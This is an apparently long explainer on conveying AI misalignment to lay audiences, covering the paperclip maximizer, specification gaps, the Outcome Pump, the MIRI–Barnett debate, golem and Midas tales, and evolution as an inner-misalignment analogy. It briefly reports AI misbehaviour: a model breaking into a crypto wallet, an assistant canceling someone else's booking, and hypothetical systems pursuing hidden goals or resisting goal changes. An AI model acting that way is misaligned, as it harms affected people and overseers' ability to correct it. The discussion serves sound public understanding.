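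Yudkowsky noticed that newcomers tend to have one of two reactions. People who greatly respect intelligence can imagine a very powerful AI but can't see why it would bother with paperclips. People who think of AI as a lifeless thing that follows orders can imagine it making paperclips but don't believe it could become so powerful. The comparison with the generous visitor helps only the first group. Pinker also has a version of the second doubt. He argues that intelligence is no "miraculous elixir", and that any system must gather its knowledge of the messy world one domain at a time. The paperclip story doesn't answer this objection, because the AI's power is one of its premises.

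### "Chatbots have no single goal"

Someone who uses a chatbot every day may reasonably feel that the story is out of date. The forum post *What to think of the Paperclip Maximizer thought experiment 21 years later?* argues that the story seemed relevant when the most promising route to powerful AI was to reward a system for reaching a goal. A system rewarded for speed, for example, might find some bizarre way of moving fast. But developers train language models on a series of narrower tasks, beginning with predicting the next word. A listener could add that a chatbot will discuss poetry or tax and would refuse a request to turn the planet into paperclips.

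Much of this is true, and the explainer should say so. Today's chatbots are not paperclip maximizers, and their refusals are evidence that training can instill much of what developers intend. The refusals are also a good answer to the factory version, in which the AI carries out any order it gets. They are a weaker answer to the second version, because they show how a model responds to a request, and the danger in that version doesn't begin with a request. Developers also still use rewards in the later stages of a chatbot's training.

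Yudkowsky has said that giving the maximizer a single goal only makes the story easier to explain. He expects the same result from a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things. That holds if none of those goals depends on people being alive and well. If one does, and carries enough weight, the story could end quite differently. People disagree about whether training on human writing and judgments gives AI systems such a goal, and the number of goals doesn't resolve that disagreement.

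### "The story is about us, not about machines"

In an October 2026 essay for Engelsberg Ideas, Erik Larson objects that such stories reveal more about our own fears than about AI. He places the paperclip maximizer in a long history of thought experiments, beginning with Leibniz, who imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that push one another, with nothing to explain a perception. Larson also cites Einstein, who at 16 imagined keeping pace with a ray of light.

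The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested that technologists who fear a ruthless AI are really describing their own companies. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) mocked this reasoning by joking that Watson and Crick imagined DNA as two intertwined molecules because they worked closely together. The resemblance proves nothing about DNA's structure, which scientists can check. Likewise, someone's reasons for inventing the paperclip story don't show whether its claims are true.

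The story is also an unlikely projection of human fears. People usually fear enemies who want power or revenge, but Bostrom chose a goal with no human appeal because he thought that treating a superintelligence like a person led to mistakes. The story doesn't depend on the AI having an inner life either, so Leibniz's puzzle about perception doesn't affect it. But Larson is right that an invented scenario is not evidence about real machines. Einstein's beam of light was valuable because it gradually led to a theory that physicists could test. The paperclip story is useful in a similar way if it leads people to examine what trained systems have learned.

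### A retelling that keeps the point

The left-hand column below can be read straight down as a story. The right-hand column explains why each sentence differs from the factory version.

| The story | What the change does |
|---|---|
| A company wants an AI that does useful scientific research, so it trains one by rewarding good results. | Nobody asks for paperclips, and nobody is stupid or wicked |
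| The AI does excellent work and passes its tests. | Meets the objection that engineers would test it first |
| But training has left it valuing something the company never chose, and nobody can see this by looking at the numbers inside it. | Moves the failure from the order to the training |
| Let's say it values a tiny shape, a bit like a paperclip. It could be anything that people would find worthless. | Marks the paperclip as a placeholder and not a prediction |
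| It knows perfectly well that people don't want a world full of these shapes, but knowing that doesn't change what it values. | Answers the charge that the AI is too clever to be so stupid |
| It has nothing against people. It just needs materials and energy to make more of the shape, and people need those too. | Gives a reason for the conflict without malice or greed |
| If it became much more capable than we are, we might not be able to stop it. | Presents the AI's power as a condition, which a listener can question separately |

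The third sentence is the most likely to puzzle people, and the game-playing system that ran past its coin is a real case that supports it. But that system learned a goal close to the intended one, so a listener may fairly ask why a more capable AI would end up with a goal as remote as making tiny shapes. The answer is that the shape is an extreme example, chosen to make the logic easy to see.

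## Answering "just write better instructions"

A listener who hears about the factory owner and his paperclips may reasonably conclude that a more careful order would have prevented the disaster. People manage dangerous things by spelling out what they want in contracts, prescriptions and safety manuals. Many chatbot users have also found that a fuller prompt gets a better answer.

The objection has grown stronger as computers have improved at inferring what people mean. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* opens with DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a command on a computer that the columnist learned to program many years ago. After an error, the columnist could type DWIM and the machine would try to work out the intended command, which it managed surprisingly often. Today's language models usually do the same with ordinary requests. If someone asks for a quick way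 to get rid of a headache, they suggest painkillers rather than something fatal. So a listener can argue that careful instructions would leave nothing to go wrong, and that a modern AI would understand careless ones anyway.

The objection "just write better instructions" covers two arguments that need separate answers. People who keep proposing extra clauses need an explanation of why a list of wants leaves things out. The answer to "but it would know what I meant" is that an instruction is not the same as the AI's goal, and that training determines whether a system acts on what it understands.

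### What a list leaves out

Suppose a town has 100 units of resources to divide among water, food, health care and schools. It now spends 70 on water and 10 on each of the others. The mayor tells an AI to provide as much food, health care and schooling as it can, and doesn't mention water because the taps have always worked. The AI starts moving units out of water and divides them equally among the other three.

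The outcome depends on how the four goods combine to produce the town's well-being. Well-being might be the fourth root of their product, so that it falls to zero if any good is missing. Or it might be the sum of their square roots, so that plenty of one good can partly make up for the lack of another.

| Units for water | Units for each other good | Well-being: fourth root of the product | Well-being: sum of square roots |
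|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 16.3 | 17.9 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 4 | 32 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 33 | 13.8 | 18.2 |
| 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 17.3 |

At first the instruction works very well, because the town was neglecting the three goods that the mayor named. An even split gives the best result in both columns. But moving units out of water still raises the AI's score, so the AI keeps doing it until water has none left. The town's result then falls to zero if the goods multiply, but only from 20 to about 17.3 if they add. An explainer therefore shouldn't claim that every omission is fatal, since forgetting water is much worse than forgetting flower beds.

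Adding water to the list works in a town with four goods. But nobody has a complete list of what people care about, and the things that have never caused trouble are the easiest to forget.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a general version of this problem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. The paper proves that if the robot's efforts settle into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by trading a little of it for more of a mentioned attribute, so it would not yet have settled.

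That result alone doesn't make the outcome bad, as the two researchers point out. They also identify when harm is guaranteed. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall low enough to outweigh the gains. In the town, running out of water outweighs everything else if the goods are multiplied together. If they are added, the town loses only water's own contribution, which was 5 at the even split, and gains in the other goods offset nearly half of that loss.

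Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two in the goal, because community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. The two researchers found the same pattern for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen, so choosing a different pair would not have prevented the fall.

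The mathematics describes a robot that pursues its goal without limit, which no existing system does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among work on reducing the risk from badly specified objectives by limiting how hard a system optimizes. The town example roughly shows why a limit might help, since an AI that stopped after moving 45 units would have done only good.

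Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied two other remedies. In the first, the robot keeps everything unmentioned exactly as it was. If it can do this, gains on the list are real gains, but it would have to avoid disturbing a large and unknown set of things. The second remedy partly supports the listener. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and rewrites the instruction to name whatever now matters most. The mayor's list was right at the start but went out of date once the town had an even split.

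There is a proof that regularly rewriting a robot's goal brings steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and doesn't stop people from changing its goal. If it might waste resources, the only option guaranteed to be safe is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing. So an explainer can agree that instructions should get better over time, and add that this works only while people can still correct the system.

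### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) makes the point about omissions with a story. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you use a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to keep resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. If you set it for heads and toss a coin, you will see heads.

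The pump doesn't understand English, so you hold up a photograph to let its scanners identify your mother, and you set it to favor futures in which she is farther from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button and a built-in setting against any future in which the user presses it. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes you, an outcome that scores very well because you never pressed the button.

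If you rule out explosions, your mother might instead fall from a second-story window and break her neck. You could forbid that too, but you would then have to decide about burns, trauma, and whether the family dog may die fetching a fireman. Yudkowsky observes that "get my mother out of the building" sounds safe only because a human rescuer would never consider blowing it up. People reject such plans without noticing, so they don't think to forbid them.

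Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". As a general rule this is too strong, since the town that lost its water still had most of its well-being if well-being is the sum of separate goods. He himself sets aside genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. His conclusion fits best where a device can reach almost any outcome and the wish omits things that nothing else can replace.

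The story is easy to misread now that people talk to machines that would obviously know you wanted your mother alive. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note complaining that people were citing the essay as proof that he expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the example shows how complicated human values are and isn't literally about AI. The complexity matters because an AI would have to *want* that complicated thing, whether or not it could easily understand it.

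The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so an explainer who uses it should say so early and use it only to show what a wish leaves out. For the same reason, the story is a poor choice for a listener whose doubt is about whether an AI would understand the request.

### The genie that knows what you meant

Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" fits that doubt better. Its narrator summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled and ends up sitting in a heap of ashes. He reasons that a superintelligence can't have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to grant the wish, and that nobody built it to hate him. He concludes that the disaster is impossible and the world is saved. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understood him perfectly but didn't have the goal of doing what he meant.

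The natural reply is to tell the AI to do what people mean. Bensinger answered that developers have to build that aim into an early system, before it is clever enough to work out what they meant by it. A later version may understand them completely, but it will use that understanding to pursue whatever goals it already has.

Parts of the essay have dated. It assumes that programmers write an AI's goal by hand, and in 2023 Bensinger said that some of its points seemed false or confusingly written. He wrote it soon after first encountering the subject, before he worked for MIRI. Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that the essay's genie cares a great deal about the goal its makers wrote down and is indifferent only to what they intended by it. Bensinger largely accepted this correction. The essay is therefore mainly about a badly specified goal,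 although people now often use its title to describe an AI that learned the wrong goal in training.

A trained model receives an instruction as text, and how it responds depends on its training. Usually it responds as intended. But the OpenAI model that broke into a crypto wallet had first questioned whether doing so was ethical, and a longer instruction might or might not have stopped it.

A salesman on commission is a useful comparison. He knows the cheaper phone would suit a customer, but he sells the more expensive one because his employer rewards him for it. He already understands what the customer needs, so explaining it more clearly won't help much. Rewards can likewise shape an AI's behavior without improving or damaging its understanding. The comparison is imperfect because the salesman likes money, and an AI needs no such feeling for its training to have the same effect.

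Training may also teach understanding more reliably than it teaches good goals. In the discussion under Barnett's post, Bensinger argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. Poor reasoning about people tends to go with poor reasoning about other things, so training on almost any difficult task will correct it. The same training needn't correct a lack of concern for human welfare, since a system that cares less about people can be just as good at a task like astronomy.

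Another participant objected that training discourages whatever developers decide to penalize. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, then bad conduct lowers the system's score as much as a factual error does. Bensinger replied that an AI with some unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi, could score just as well if it had worked out that pleasing its developers would help it achieve that goal. The example doesn't show whether training would produce such a system, or how often.

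### Have language models answered the older worry?

Barnett argued, in a post that started a long debate, that language models had made one part of the problem look easier than MIRI's researchers used to say. That part was value specification, which means producing something that people can consult and that judges how good an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. He stressed that he wasn't accusing the researchers of having believed that AIs would never understand human values. An AI could understand them and still be no use for value specification, because it might lie or stay silent.

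According to Barnett, MIRI had presented this task as hard because human values are complicated. His evidence included Soares's paper *The Value Learning Problem*, which says that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". An early abstract of the paper also fits Barnett's reading. In it, Soares wrote that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor".

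Barnett then pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said. He expected developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers in place of a hand-written list of values. He accepted that this wouldn't make an AI care about the answers. But it would provide one of two things that, on his reading, MIRI had called difficult, so he thought MIRI's researchers should become more optimistic.

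Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The complexity of human values matters, he wrote, because those values have to get into the AI's preferences, not just its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine but were never the main obstacle. Soares quoted another version of his abstract, according to which even a machine that understood its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". One version stresses the specification and the other what the machine does with its understanding, so it isn't surprising that careful readers disagree about what he thought was hard.

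Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to become so good with language so early. But he asked what developers gain by consulting a model when they could always have consulted a person. A similar reply in the thread was that a program could just as easily call a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks this would solve the alignment problem.

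The telephone comparison understates what Barnett was describing. Others in the thread pointed out that a stranger on the phone doesn't know the context and is far too slow to consult about every decision, whereas a model built into the system could have the context and answer at once. In the town, it could object long before the taps ran dry. That would be an improvement on any fixed list. But the AI running the budget might still ignore the objection, and the model's judgment might be unreliable in situations unlike anything in its training.

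One commenter, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but that it was an open question whether they would still care in new situations or under much greater pressure to achieve results. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could build models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on extra filters. Another commenter asked how anybody knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't have them. That is a fair challenge to anyone who is certain that a model doesn't care, though a model's good behavior doesn't prove that it does.

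A year later, Barnett regretted some careless wording and said more simply that language models usually carry out instructions the way people intend, and that the old stories about absurdly literal machines don't describe them well. An explainer should concede this at once, because anyone with a chatbot can check it. His critics' main point still holds, because neither a good understanding of human values nor a good record on ordinary requests guarantees how a much more capable system will act. Who predicted what in 2016 hardly matters to a lay audience, and Barnett himself wrote that MIRI's current arguments matter far more than its old ones.

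### What to tell a listener

The short answer takes two sentences:

> Better instructions help, but they can't list everything we care about. A powerful system that pursues the list as hard as it can may sacrifice whatever we left out. Even if the instructions were perfect, whether the AI followed them would depend on its training.

With two minutes, there is room for the town and the salesman:

Better instructions do help, and today's AI is very good at working out what people mean, but two problems remain. The first is that instructions leave things out. Suppose a town spends most of its budget on water, and the mayor asks an AI to get as much food, health care and schooling as it can for the money. He forgets to mention water because the taps have always worked. At first everyone is better off, because the town was spending too much on water, but nothing in the instruction gives the AI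 a reason to stop, so it keeps moving money until the taps run dry. The mayor could add water to the list, but the full list of what people care about is enormous, and we tend to forget the things that have never gone wrong. The second problem is that an AI can know what people want without acting on it. A clever AI would probably know that people need water, but a salesman on commission can also see that the cheaper phone would suit you and still sell you the expensive one, because that's what he gets rewarded for. Companies train AI with rewards too, and they can't simply look inside to see what it has learned to aim for. If the training went well, the AI will use its understanding to help you, but if it went badly, a clearer instruction may not fix that. So besides writing good instructions, it's worth asking how the company tested the system in situations it hadn't seen before, and whether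 people can still correct it once it's running.

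## King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the charge of fairy tales

Stories about wishes that leave something out are much older than computers, and people explaining AI misalignment still use them to show how a stated goal can go wrong. Five of these stories come up often.

King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, and a god grants the wish. His bread and wine turn to gold, and in many retellings his daughter does too.

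In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a boy has to fill a tub with water while his master is out. He uses a spell to make a broom do the work, can't remember the one that stops it, and is close to drowning when the master comes home. In Disney's *Fantasia* (1940), Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice.

W. W. Jacobs published his story "The Monkey's Paw" in 1902. Greatest Literature's *The Monkey's Paw* points out that it feels like a folk tale. In the story, a father wishes on a dried paw for £200. Soon a man from the factory where his son works tells the parents that their son has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200. They wish their son back, hear something knocking in the dark, and use the last wish to send it away.

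The genie people mention in everyday speech grants wishes exactly as worded. The golem is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life. In the version useful to writers on AI, it fetches water until the house floods.

In all five, the request stands for the goal or reward that developers specify, and the magic stands for the AI system. The loss stands for something the developers wanted but did not mention.

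| Tale | The request | What it left out | What does not carry over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Midas** | Turn what I touch to gold | Food, drink and family | A god grants the wish, and nothing has to learn a goal |
| **Apprentice** | Fetch water | When to stop | A master exists who knows the right spell |
| **Monkey's paw** | £200 | The son's life | A holy man enchanted the paw to teach people a lesson |
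| **Genie** | Any wish | Whatever the wisher took for granted | Some genies in the old tales are hostile |
| **Golem** (modern version) | Fetch water | When to stop | The rabbi's magic is a religious act |

The hostile genie can confuse an audience. In the *Thousand and One Nights*, a fisherman frees a jinni that has sworn to kill whoever releases it, and he saves himself by tricking it back into its jar. The danger comes from the jinni's oath, not from a misunderstood wish. A listener who remembers this tale will picture an AI that hates people, the idea the explainer is trying to avoid.

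### Did the old golems take orders too literally?

Many people now believe that old stories foresaw the danger of AI misalignment. Aish's *AI and the Golem* describes a golem that "follows instructions literally", likens it to the paperclip maximizer and credits Jewish folklore with seeing the danger centuries ago. Research on the legend gives little support for that last claim.

Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, traces the outline of the modern golem story to a letter by the Christian German poet Christoph Arnold, printed in 1674. In Arnold's account, a Polish rabbi called Elias makes a clay servant to help around the house. It wears an amulet with the Hebrew word *emet* (truth). Removing the first letter leaves *met* (death) and stops the servant. But the servant grows a little every day. By the time Elias acts, he can't easily reach the amulet, and the golem falls on him and crushes him.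 In an eighteenth-century version by Rabbi Jacob Emden, the golem only slaps him.

The legend of the golem of Prague came later. University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits* summarizes more than twenty years of research by Gantt Gurley and Edan Dekel into how it reached the city. In the version that became standard, which Leopold Weisel published in 1847, Rabbi Loew brings the golem to life with a slip of paper bearing the name of God. He takes the paper out for every Sabbath, until one week he forgets and the golem goes into a frenzy. Gurley reads the early stories as warnings about a forbidden act, the rabbi's imitation of divine creation.

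So one early golem is dangerous because it grows, and another because its maker forgets to switch it off. Neither takes orders too literally. The literal-minded golem seems to come from twentieth-century fiction. In 1909 a Warsaw rabbi, Yudl Rosenberg, published a book of golem stories that he passed off as an old manuscript by Rabbi Loew's son-in-law. Rosenberg's translator, Leviant (2008), notes in *Golem Revival* that some people still believe the manuscript is real. The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice* traces the familiar modern golem to Rosenberg's book and a plagiarized German reworking of it, and describes their golem as "perfectly reasonable in a literal-minded way". But according to The Forward's *A Lost Original Springs Up Anew*, Rosenberg's golem is a sweet-tempered protector rather than a menace, and Rabbi Loew lays it to rest once the king has banned trials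 based on the lie that Jews murder Christian children.

The Jewish Chronicle's *The Golem has returned but now he's not so super* recounts the flood with a golem. Rabbi Loew's wife, Pearl, is busy preparing for Passover and sends the golem for water without telling it when to stop. The article compares the flooded kitchen to Bostrom's paperclips. The episode may well be adapted from Goethe's story of the apprentice and the broom, since Gelbin calls Goethe's work an obvious model for later golem stories, though some writers in the 1840s argued that Goethe had borrowed from the golem. Going Medieval's *On AI and the golem* mentions a children's version in which the golem makes porridge, and also notes its likeness to the apprentice story. In Terry Pratchett's comic novel *Feet of Clay* (1996), golems tend to carry on with a task until somebody tells them to stop.

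An explainer can still tell the story of Pearl and the water, but shouldn't present it as ancient wisdom about machines. Golem tales also call for care. Gelbin shows that Christian writers, including Arnold's successors, used them as evidence of Jewish sorcery and "Kabbalist lies". The broom illustrates the omission claim equally well without that history. Arnold's golem is a better fit for the claim about control, because it grows too big for its maker to switch off.

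### From Wiener's broom to the genies of 2026

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), was already applying these tales to computers in 1960. He had been watching checkers programs that learned to beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) uses the apprentice to make a point about speed. If the boy had had to search his master's library for the spell that stops the broom, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener then described a bottle factory, much like the paperclip factory proposed more than forty years later. Programmed for maximum productivity, it could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

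In his best-known sentence, Wiener wrote that if we use a machine that we can't effectively interfere with once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The danger therefore needs both a faulty purpose and no chance to step in. In his later book *God & Golem, Inc.*, he explained that people normally get what they want by checking their progress and turning back before it is too late. He added that he would hate to be a passenger on the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over.

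The computer scientist Stuart Russell made Midas the standard label. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, quotes him describing a robot that pursues the wrong objective brilliantly, "to the destruction of mankind", and calling this "the old King Midas problem". In Nautilus' *Scary AI Is More "Fantasia" Than "Terminator"* (2018), Nate Soares said that laypeople often imagine the *Terminator* films when Mickey's broom would be a much better illustration. The broom does its task too well rather than rebelling. Flooding the workshop is an excellent way to be sure that the cauldron is full and stays full.

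By 2026, writers could cite real incidents alongside the tales. An explainer by Liming Zhu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, opens with Midas and the monkey's paw. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, add the apprentice, the golem and Tithonus, who received immortality but not youth and withered away. They have also proposed a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an AI agent's actions drift from what a person meant. In December, Live Science ran its extract from Walsh's *God AI* under the King Midas label.

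### Blaming the wisher

Most people who know the story of Midas learned it as a story about greed. Raghavan and Schneier grant this and say it is "also a story about language", but a few paragraphs later they write that genie stories were really warnings about hubris. They then compare the wishers to kings, generals, chief executives and bankers.

The tradition encourages this reading. *Foolish Wishes* (Ashliman, 2002), whose title implies that the wisher is at fault, collects such stories from several countries, including Charles Perrault's "The Ridiculous Wishes". The holy man who enchanted the monkey's paw did so to show that defying fate is foolish. Wiener also moralized, mocking the apprentice's laziness and writing that using the magic of automation for personal profit or nuclear war is a sin that should be called "Simony or Sorcery".

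A listener who hears the story this way will conclude that the danger comes from greedy or arrogant people, and that a modest company with good intentions would be safe. But the explainer chose the story to show that even a careful, generous developer can leave something out of a goal. Greed may well matter too, for instance if a company cuts testing short to beat a competitor.

The simplest fix is to make the wish a decent one, so that nobody deserves what happens. The family in Jacobs's story is not rich and wishes for a modest £200. The Midas story is easy to alter. His people are starving, so he wishes for the golden touch to buy them grain, and the grain turns to gold as he hands it out.

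### Looking for a wiser wish

The tales also lead audiences to look for better wording. Tithonus should clearly have asked for youth, and Midas should have made an exception for food. The apprentice's troubles end as soon as the sorcerer says the right words. Live Science's summary of the Walsh extract also attributes the danger to "a poorly thought out prompt". The page's headline describes the AI as "ruthless", so a reader may picture a careless user and a cruel machine, although the Midas story needs neither.

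Raghavan and Schneier avoid this mistake. They write that Midas could not have listed every restriction on his wish in advance, and that nobody who gives a task to an AI agent can either. Their claim that AI cannot yet grasp the unstated context of a request is less convincing, because today's chatbots do so with most ordinary requests.

Russell proposes that the robot treat a request only as evidence of what a person wants, rather than that Midas word his wish better. In his approach, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot share a decision problem. The robot's only purpose is to make the person happy, but it doesn't know at first what would do that and has to learn by watching her. Such a robot at Midas's court would have asked whether he meant his food, drink and relatives too. It might then have suggested that he point at a few objects and say a magic word. This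 is a good ending for the story because it shifts the listener's attention from how the wish is worded to whether the robot checks what he meant.

Zhu suggests a different kind of check. Before anyone lets the genie out of the bottle, a supervising AI asks it how it plans to grant the wish, and a person or another AI inspects the plan. It is hard to foresee every harmful method, but easy to object to a plan that includes "cancel somebody else's booking". Zhu adds that the old stories gave people only one chance to get the wish right, but the owner of the monkey's paw had three wishes and used two of them to deal with the consequences of the first. He never had a chance to see beforehand how the paw would produce the money he wished for.

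Russell's remedy depends on developers being able to give a robot the purpose of making people happy. Soares doubts that they know how to do this with a very capable system. He says that Mickey successfully aimed his broom and still got a flood. Even if developers knew exactly which aim to give a system, they would still have to get the system to pursue it. Soares considers this problem more important than the one *Fantasia* illustrates, although he recommended the film. For an explainer who wants to show that training can produce the wrong goal, the coin is a better example than the broom.

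### "That's a myth" and "that's a religion"

Stories about magic make it easy for skeptics to dismiss AI risk as fantasy. In *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski calls the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope". Later in the talk he calls belief in such a machine a form of religion whose followers imagine building the equivalent of a god. The science writer Philip Ball uses similar language in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). The summary beneath the title states that people who work in AI "are not gurus" and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

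Whether a claim sounds like myth or sober engineering doesn't determine whether it is true. Cegłowski himself gives a good example, the fear before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The idea sounds like scripture, but he calls it a legitimate concern, because two nitrogen atoms can fuse and release a great deal of energy. Physicists at Los Alamos rejected the fear because they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

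The example also helps the skeptic. Cegłowski notes that the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation to show whether a superintelligence would be safe or dangerous. A skeptic can add that people have predicted the end of the world many times and always been wrong. That record is a fair reason to ask for strong evidence before believing the next prediction, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the argument.

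Wiener anticipated the fairy-tale objection. He wrote that we should expect disasters "not merely in the world of fairy tales" but wherever two very different agents work toward a common purpose and one has not fully told the other what that purpose is, which can happen without magic. His article also bears on Ball's complaint in *Prospect* that the AI industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. Wiener was a mathematics professor writing in *Science* in 1960, long before today's AI companies existed, and he already thought that machines might come to dominate people. So the companies didn't invent the worry, though they may have spread it and may profit from it.

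An explainer who says that a claim isn't wrong just because it resembles a fairy tale also has to accept that the fairy tale doesn't support the claim. AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety, advises readers to treat such tales as illustrations rather than arguments and not to generalize from fiction. When somebody says "that's a fairy tale", a good answer is, "Yes, and it isn't evidence about AI. I told it to show what I mean by leaving something out of a request. Here is a real case."

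### Where a myth still helps

A myth works best as a short opening for the claim that a stated goal can leave out what matters. The Midas story takes ten seconds to tell, and most audiences already know it. The real case should follow at once, before the audience starts thinking about greed or magic. Zhu does this, moving from Midas and the monkey's paw to AI agents within a few sentences. Raghavan and Schneier put three incidents first and the myths afterward, which may be safer with an already skeptical audience. Nobody has tested which order people understand better.

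With a listener who has already called the subject science fiction or a religion, it is better to skip the myth and begin with the incident. For everyone else, the opening can be as short as this:

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgetting that this would include his food. Not long ago, somebody in Australia asked an AI assistant to move them up the waiting list for a gym class, and it canceled another person's booking to do it. The user hadn't asked for that and, like Midas, probably hadn't thought to rule it out.

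## Evolution and contraception as an example of training that misses its target

Human evolution can show how training might produce the wrong goal. Over thousands of generations, it selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly want other things. The stories of Midas and the enchanted broom can't show this, because nothing in them learns a goal.

Natural selection needs only inheritance, variation and time. Suppose a gene variant gives its carriers 1 percent more surviving offspring than other people. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1 percent each generation, and by a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years. Leaving luck aside, a variant that started in one person in 10,000 would by then have spread to about two thirds of the population. Selection tends to raise what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly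 the number of copies of its genes an organism passes on, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes.

Our ancestors didn't need to know about genes to pass them on. People who enjoyed sex had more children. People who liked sweet things ate more ripe fruit and honey, which gave them energy, and those who cared about their standing in the group gained allies and mates. Their descendants inherited these drives rather than a wish to copy genes.

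Then people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. A couple using the pill can satisfy their sex drive without conceiving a child, and someone who puts sucralose in their coffee gets the sweet taste but almost no energy. The drives work as they always did, but satisfying them no longer reliably leads to more copies of a person's genes.

| In human evolution | In AI training | Where the match is loose |
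|---|---|---|
| Selection makes some genes more common | The training program adjusts the model's weights | Genes build a brain, which then does its own learning |
| Genetic fitness | The reward | Developers choose a reward, but nobody chose fitness |
| Drives for sex, sweetness and status | The goals a model learns | People feel their drives, and the comparison doesn't require a model to feel anything |
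| Contraception and sweeteners | Situations that training didn't cover | Contraception took thousands of generations to arrive, while a model may meet something new on its first day of use |

This is a case of inner misalignment, like the game-playing system that ran past the coin. Selection always acted on fitness itself, so a badly chosen measure can't explain the misalignment.

### From a technical paper to a popular book

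*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes technical use of the comparison. It defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that searches through possible plans and picks the ones that score well on some objective of its own. It distinguishes that objective from the base objective, the score that the training process uses to select models. Evolution illustrates the difference. Plants follow fixed routines that selection has tuned. Humans also plan, so they can do entirely new things, such as building computers, and their plans can score very badly on fitness. The paper gives the decision not to have children as a possible example.

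In a footnote, the researchers say they don't expect the analogy "to live up to intense scrutiny". They call it evocative and, to some extent, an existence proof, meaning a real case that shows something can happen.

The paper also explains why training might produce a substitute goal. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would avoid stubbing her toe only after working out that an injury might slightly lower her chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need that reasoning. Training may likewise produce goals that are easy to act on and that went along with high scores. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that has learned to collect as much dust as possible. It cleans well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust, but once it discovers the soil in the potted plants, it starts collecting that instead.

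Yudkowsky and Soares brought the comparison to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Economist Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* paraphrases the book's argument that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Its examples are ice cream, sucralose, sex with contraception, and peacocks' taste for enormous tails, all of which would have been very hard to predict. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* applies this to AI. Developers can't insert a wish to be helpful, so they train on outward signs such as people's approval. A more powerful system might then find that drugging people gets it the most approval. Or it might have picked up an odd preference whose best fulfillment is as far from human flourishing as sucralose is from sugar.

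The book's claim about prediction goes further than the 2019 paper's point that the two objectives can differ. Hanson doubted that you can learn nothing about a mind from how it was trained. A reader of Overcoming Bias answered that the book claims only that the details are unpredictable. Someone who knew what early humans ate could have guessed that their descendants would like fat, sugar and salt, but not that they would choose ice cream over raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes. The reader's version is easier to defend, but it requires more from the rest of the book's argument, because a system whose tastes are broadly predictable might be broadly safe.

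### Were modern people ever "trained" in the past?

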